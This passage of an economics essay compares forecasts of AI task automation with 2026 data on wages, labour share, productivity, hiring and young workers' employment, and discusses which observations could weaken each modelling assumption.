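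Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using more than 17,000 ratings of AI output by workers on over 3,000 text-based O*NET tasks. They found little sign of waves. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50 percent in mid-2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most text tasks by 2029, at a quality just good enough to use.

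In those figures the failure rate fell from 50 to 35 percent in 15 months, a fall of about a quarter per year. At that pace it would be about 11 percent by late 2029, in the middle of the forecast range. A Pareto tail predicts a constant pace, but two measurements can't show whether the pace will hold. The result also fits a bounded distribution whose hardest task is far beyond what AI can do now. The sample contains only work that AI can do in text, and the raters judged finished pieces of work rather than whether a firm could rely on the system every day.

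*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closest to putting compute on the horizontal axis. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with the help of one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8 percent. More compute accounted for 56 percent of the gain and better algorithms for the rest. The gains were smaller for tasks in which the AI had to use other software.

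This is slow compared with a horizon that grows tenfold a year. The two results don't conflict, because Merali measured how much a model helps a person who stays in charge, and the person's own reading and deciding limit the time saved. For the distribution of task complexity, the experiment is most useful as evidence that compute drives performance on paid work. It can't show where the tail ends, since a person completed every task.

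### What people already give to AI

Researchers can look at what people use AI for instead of testing it. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by the O*NET task they resemble. Its first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), analysed about four million conversations. Software development and writing made up nearly half of them. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, but for at least three-quarters in only about 4 percent.

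An index of use covers millions of conversations about real work, a scale no panel of judges can match, but it is a poor measure of what AI can do. A task may be missing because AI can't do it, because the people who do it have never tried using AI, or because they use another company's system. In most of the conversations, people worked with Claude rather than handing a task over, so a task that appears in the data isn't necessarily automated. The number of tasks in the data could also rise for years because more people signed up, even if AI didn't become more capable.

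Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, ask language models to rate how far AI can automate each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. This gives every task a rating, including those that no system can do. The ratings agree with assessments by independent experts, which supports them near today's frontier but much less in the tail, where the language models and the experts are both guessing. In their economic model, moderate progress raises average wages by 28 percent if every worker adopts AI, but by 0.3 percent once the cost of adoption is included.

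Physical work is almost absent from this evidence. Hinchcliffe cites one exception, a simulation called RoboDojo in which a general AI model controls two robot arms. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent. Simulated objects don't slip or break in all the ways real ones do, and the tests include nothing like a leaking pipe behind a cluttered cupboard. If Moravec was right about which skills are hardest for machines, much of the upper tail may be work that few of these tests include.

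## Testing the assumptions against wages, income and jobs

Official statistics cover all paid work, including the physical jobs that most AI tests leave out, and they measure what the models forecast, such as wages, profits and investment.

### Where the predictions overlap

The table shows where Korinek and Suh's calibrated economy ends up under three assumptions. In the first two, task complexity has an endless Pareto tail, and in the third, machines can eventually do even the hardest task. The return on capital is measured before subtracting wear and tear.

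| Quantity | Starting point | Endless tail, 1% of remaining tasks automated a year | Endless tail, 12% a year | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1.40 | grows 2% a year | grows 12% a year | falls to 0.50 |
| Labour share | 66% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Return on capital | 16% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Investment as a share of output | about 25% | 40% | 56% | 56% |

The last two columns describe opposite futures for workers but differ only in the wage. Output grows 18 percent a year in both, so a falling labour share, high returns and an investment boom would fit either one. Even the wage is little help in telling them apart early on, because Korinek expected wages to rise at first in all his scenarios.

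The baseline model has a single wage, so only the extension with unequal workers makes predictions about pay gaps. In that extension, a widening pay gap between work that is hard to automate and work exposed to automation would show that the automation frontier is moving, but not whether the tasks beyond it ever run out.

### Estimating the current rate of automation

Official data on pay and the labour share are enough to estimate the rate of automation in this model. As long as labour is scarce and σ is 0.5, the annual percentage change in the labour share is half the percentage growth in the wage, minus the percentage of people's remaining tasks that are automated that year. Wage growth counts by half because firms buy about 0.5 percent less human work when its price rises 1 percent, so they spend about 0.5 percent more on it. If wages grow 2 percent and people lose 1 percent of their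 remaining tasks, the labour share stays the same.

*Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reported that American output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation rose 0.7 percent. The labour share was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the labour share fell by about 1.7 percent over the year, or 0.9 percentage points. Adding half of the 0.7 percent rise in real pay gives an automation rate of about 2 percent a year.

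The next table compares this with the model's results under other assumptions, for the same year and the same rise in pay. The AGI scenarios start at the end of 2023, when Korinek published them.

| Assumption | Remaining tasks automated over the year | Fall in the labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% | 0.3 points |
| American average since 1950 | 1.7% | 0.7 points |
| **Official figures** | **about 2%** | **0.9 points** |
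| Full automation after 20 years | 5.5% | 2.8 points |
| Thick tail (λ = 0.029), effective compute growing twelvefold a year | 7% | 3.6 points |
| Full automation after 5 years | 31% | 16 points |

The five-year scenario has already failed as a description of the American economy. It predicted that wages would collapse after about three years, which is around now, and they have not. The twenty-year scenario predicted a fall in the labour share three times as large as the actual one. The model's defenders can reply that firms are slow to adopt AI and have automated far less than the most advanced systems allow. That may be true, but then the model's dates for wages are wrong even if its dates for AI are right.

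The 2 percent figure is rough. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that hourly wages grew 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose 3.7 percent, so by that measure real pay fell about 0.7 percent. Using that fall instead lowers the estimate to about 1.3 percent. If people are also getting better at the tasks they keep, the true rate is lower still.

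The labour share can also fall for reasons other than automation. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the year, which could reflect market power or strong demand. Pay usually adjusts about once a year, so a sudden rise in productivity lowers the labour share until wages catch up. These explanations suggest that 2 percent is too high, so it is hard to argue from these data that automation has sped up much beyond its historical pace.

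They also can't show whether human work has a hardest task. On the bounded curve with β at 1, if the hardest task were 50 years away, the rate would be 2 percent now and 2.5 percent in ten years. That difference is far too small to detect in data this noisy.

### Forecasts to 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, whose forecasts can be checked against the same statistics. Korinek and Jones, who usually take different sides in the growth debate, wrote it with three others. The model sets σ at 0.5 and the initial labour share at 60 percent. It puts 62 percent of workers in cognitive occupations and assumes AI doesn't affect the work of the rest.

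The model uses an S-shaped curve, rather than a distribution of complexity, for the share of all human tasks that AI can affect. This share can never exceed 62 percent. A second curve gives the share of those tasks for which people actually use AI. In mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of human tasks and people used it for 10 percent of those, so it was involved in about 1.4 percent of all human tasks. The three scenarios differ in how fast these curves rise and in how much AI replaces people rather than helping them.

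| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly output growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
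| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Net of new tasks, people lose an average of about 0.2, 2 and 9 percent of their remaining tasks a year to AI in the three cases. Ordinary automation adds to these losses, so the substantial case roughly doubles the historical rate.

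Almost all the differences between the cases appear after 2027, so we can't yet use today's figures to choose between them. For example, the labour share fell by about 0.9 points in a year, which matches the average pace of the substantial case. But a technology involved in 1.4 percent of tasks is too small to have caused that fall, so something else probably explains most of it.

Investment should give an earlier signal. Without AI, the model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. By 2030, AI makes it 2.3, 13.8 or 56.3 percent larger, depending on the case, which adds capital worth about one month, six months or two years of output. In the extreme case, the country would have to spend about half of its output on extra capital every year until 2030, in addition to the quarter it would invest anyway. Foreign investors could pay for some of it, but that much investment is still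 hard to believe.

The paper acknowledges that the capital supply it assumes responds more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. It justifies this on the grounds that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. In the extreme case, this assumption makes the average wage 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If capital responds a third as strongly, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. The lower figure seems more plausible, if the extreme case happens at all.

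In August 2026, Anthropic also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how widely people would use it. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do. When Anthropic ran the answers through the model, the median result was output 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial case. Respondents did not forecast output themselves, and only 3,259 answered every question the calculation needs.

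People were more cautious about their own jobs. The median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, as measured by the list of eight tasks, but only 27 percent when asked about their own working hours. Perhaps people overrate what is special about their jobs, but they also know about parts of the work that no list mentions. Benchmarks miss those parts too, which makes them unreliable as a measure of the tail.

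The paper lists other gaps in the model. It leaves out robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also omits most of the feedback from AI research to further automation, so it can't produce a singularity. Business cycles, financial crises and catastrophic risks are missing too. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) stresses that the model doesn't account for lost spending. If many workers lost their incomes, firms would sell less and lay off more people, so the extreme case could have higher unemployment and lower output than the model forecasts. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, lets readers set their own assumptions.

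### Growth and hiring in 2026

One quarter of fast growth is weak evidence, especially when the estimates are still being revised. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but a month earlier the official estimate was 3.6 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in total output at 4.3 percent. Batten (2026), in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*, reported second-quarter growth of 1.5 percent in August, and the official figure is now 2.2 percent.

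Over a full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent, barely more than the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly, which fits the idea that AI speeds up office work but not physical work. However, manufacturing productivity had hardly grown since 2007 anyway.

Batten also found that corporate profits rose 22.8 percent in the year to the second quarter, and that business spending on equipment and intellectual property contributed much of the growth in output. The models predict both when automation raises the return on capital. But both also fit an ordinary investment boom, or Korinek and Suh's extension, in which a shortage of computers brings high profits until firms build enough.

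Hiring is weak. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) suggested that the surge in productivity could explain why hiring is weak while the economy grows. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reported that pay has lagged behind productivity.

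However, unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, whereas displacement by machines would normally raise it. Rainey's simpler explanation is that the labour force shrank by a million people in a year. Carl Weinberg, an economist he quotes, thinks firms have few idle people left to hire. A shrinking workforce could account for slow job growth even if AI had no effect on employment. But it should also push wages up, and real pay has hardly moved. Displaced workers who give up looking for a job also leave the labour force, so the low unemployment rate doesn't entirely rule out AI as a cause.

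### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is displacing anyone yet, it may be people at the start of their careers, who tend to get the simpler tasks in an occupation. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared employment of workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44, both in industries that are highly exposed to AI and in other industries. By late 2025, employment of the younger workers in exposed industries was about 16 percent lower than expected from the other groups' trends. Employment of the older workers in the same industries had risen slightly, but within the margin of error.

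Household survey data up to September 2026 show a similar fall of 12 percent. But the fall shrinks to 2 percent, which could easily be chance, when each combination of occupation, state and month has equal weight.

Meng and Chen then applied the same method to two periods before generative AI existed. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, young workers in the same industries fell behind by 15 and 18 percent. Firms seem to stop hiring beginners in these jobs whenever they become cautious. Unlike in the earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries kept their jobs in the recent one. Meng and Chen conclude from the data that they can neither attribute the decline to AI nor rule out AI or interest rates as a cause.

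Other studies that Meng and Chen summarize reach different conclusions. Payroll records show weaker employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and one study of American firms found that those adopting AI slowed their junior hiring. Danish research linking workers to AI use at their workplaces found no such decline. Another study found weaker employment among young adults both with and without college degrees, which is hard to explain by AI in office work alone. Companies that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more junior software engineers.

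The age pattern could become more informative over time. If the frontier is moving up to harder tasks within each occupation, the decline should spread to workers in their thirties and forties, and its speed would help show how closely the harder tasks are bunched in complexity. If firms are only being cautious, young people's employment should recover when hiring does, as it would after an ordinary slump.

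### Shenk's indicators

In May 2026 Shenk proposed three kinds of data for settling the dispute between Acemoglu and Korinek: pay gaps between occupations, the depth of AI adoption and the productivity of research. He thought at the time that all three favoured the sceptics. Pay gaps were not shrinking, fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors used AI, and research productivity showed no upturn.

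Pay gaps between occupations are the most relevant measure for the distribution of tasks. Under Shenk's rule, Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value, and Korinek is right if pay gaps shrink across occupations faster than retraining could explain. But the rule can give the wrong answer. In Anthropic's extreme case, AI advances very quickly, cognitive pay falls, and electricians and other tradespeople earn a third more. Under Shenk's rule, that could count as support for Acemoglu. The order in which occupations fall behind in pay would be a better test. If copywriters fall behind first, then accountants and lawyers, the frontier is moving up to more complex tasks.

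Pay also adjusts slowly. Anthropic's extreme case assumes that half of the gap between actual and market-clearing pay for cognitive work closes each year. If closing half of the gap took seven years, cognitive workers would earn 2.8 percent more in 2030 than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed. If pay adjusted immediately, they would earn 42 percent less than without AI, and only 2.6 percent would be unemployed. Stable pay gaps are therefore reassuring only if unemployment in the exposed occupations is also stable.

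Adoption figures help show how far firms' use of AI lags behind what it can do. Anthropic cites a Census survey from late 2025 in which 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. If adoption became deep and widespread, including in regulated sectors such as health care, and the labour share still didn't fall faster, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation for why the predictions of rapid automation had failed.

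Research productivity is the slowest of the three indicators because patents and drug approvals take years. They also don't capture mathematical results such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Shenk's observation that research showed no upturn was reasonable in May, but mathematical results in the following months show how quickly such an observation can become outdated.

### What would count against each assumption

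The next table gives the earliest date at which the statistics could seriously weaken each assumption. Each date allows for at least a year or two of data, because the labour share can move by a percentage point in a single year for other reasons.

| Assumption | Observation against it | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Automation stays slow | The labour share falls by 2.5 points or more a year for two years while real pay is flat | late 2028 |
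| Full automation of the economy by 2043 | The labour share falls by a point a year or less although AI use is widespread | 2028 or 2029 |
| Anthropic's extreme case | Investment is still near a quarter of output at the end of 2027 | early 2028 |
| Investment keeps up with automation | Real pay falls for two years while the return on capital rises | late 2028 |
| Human work has no hardest task | The rate of automation keeps rising although the frontier's growth is steady | late 2030s, if the hardest task is decades away |

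None of these observations would be conclusive. A recession could produce the first, and an electricity shortage could hold back investment even if AI were ready to replace people. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek suggests that energy, food and housing may become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour. In that case, scarce resources might explain falling real wages better than the distribution of tasks.

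Anthropic's model also offers a test of σ. In occupations that AI doesn't affect, employment should grow by the growth in output per worker minus σ times the growth in pay. In the substantial case, output per worker is about 8 percent higher by 2030 and pay in those occupations is about 6 percent higher, so employment there should be about 5 percent higher if σ is 0.5. If σ is 2, employment should instead be about 4 percent lower, because customers would switch away from the more expensive work. Official statistics already record employment and pay by occupation, so economists could run this test by 2030 if AI has a large enough effect on the economy by then.
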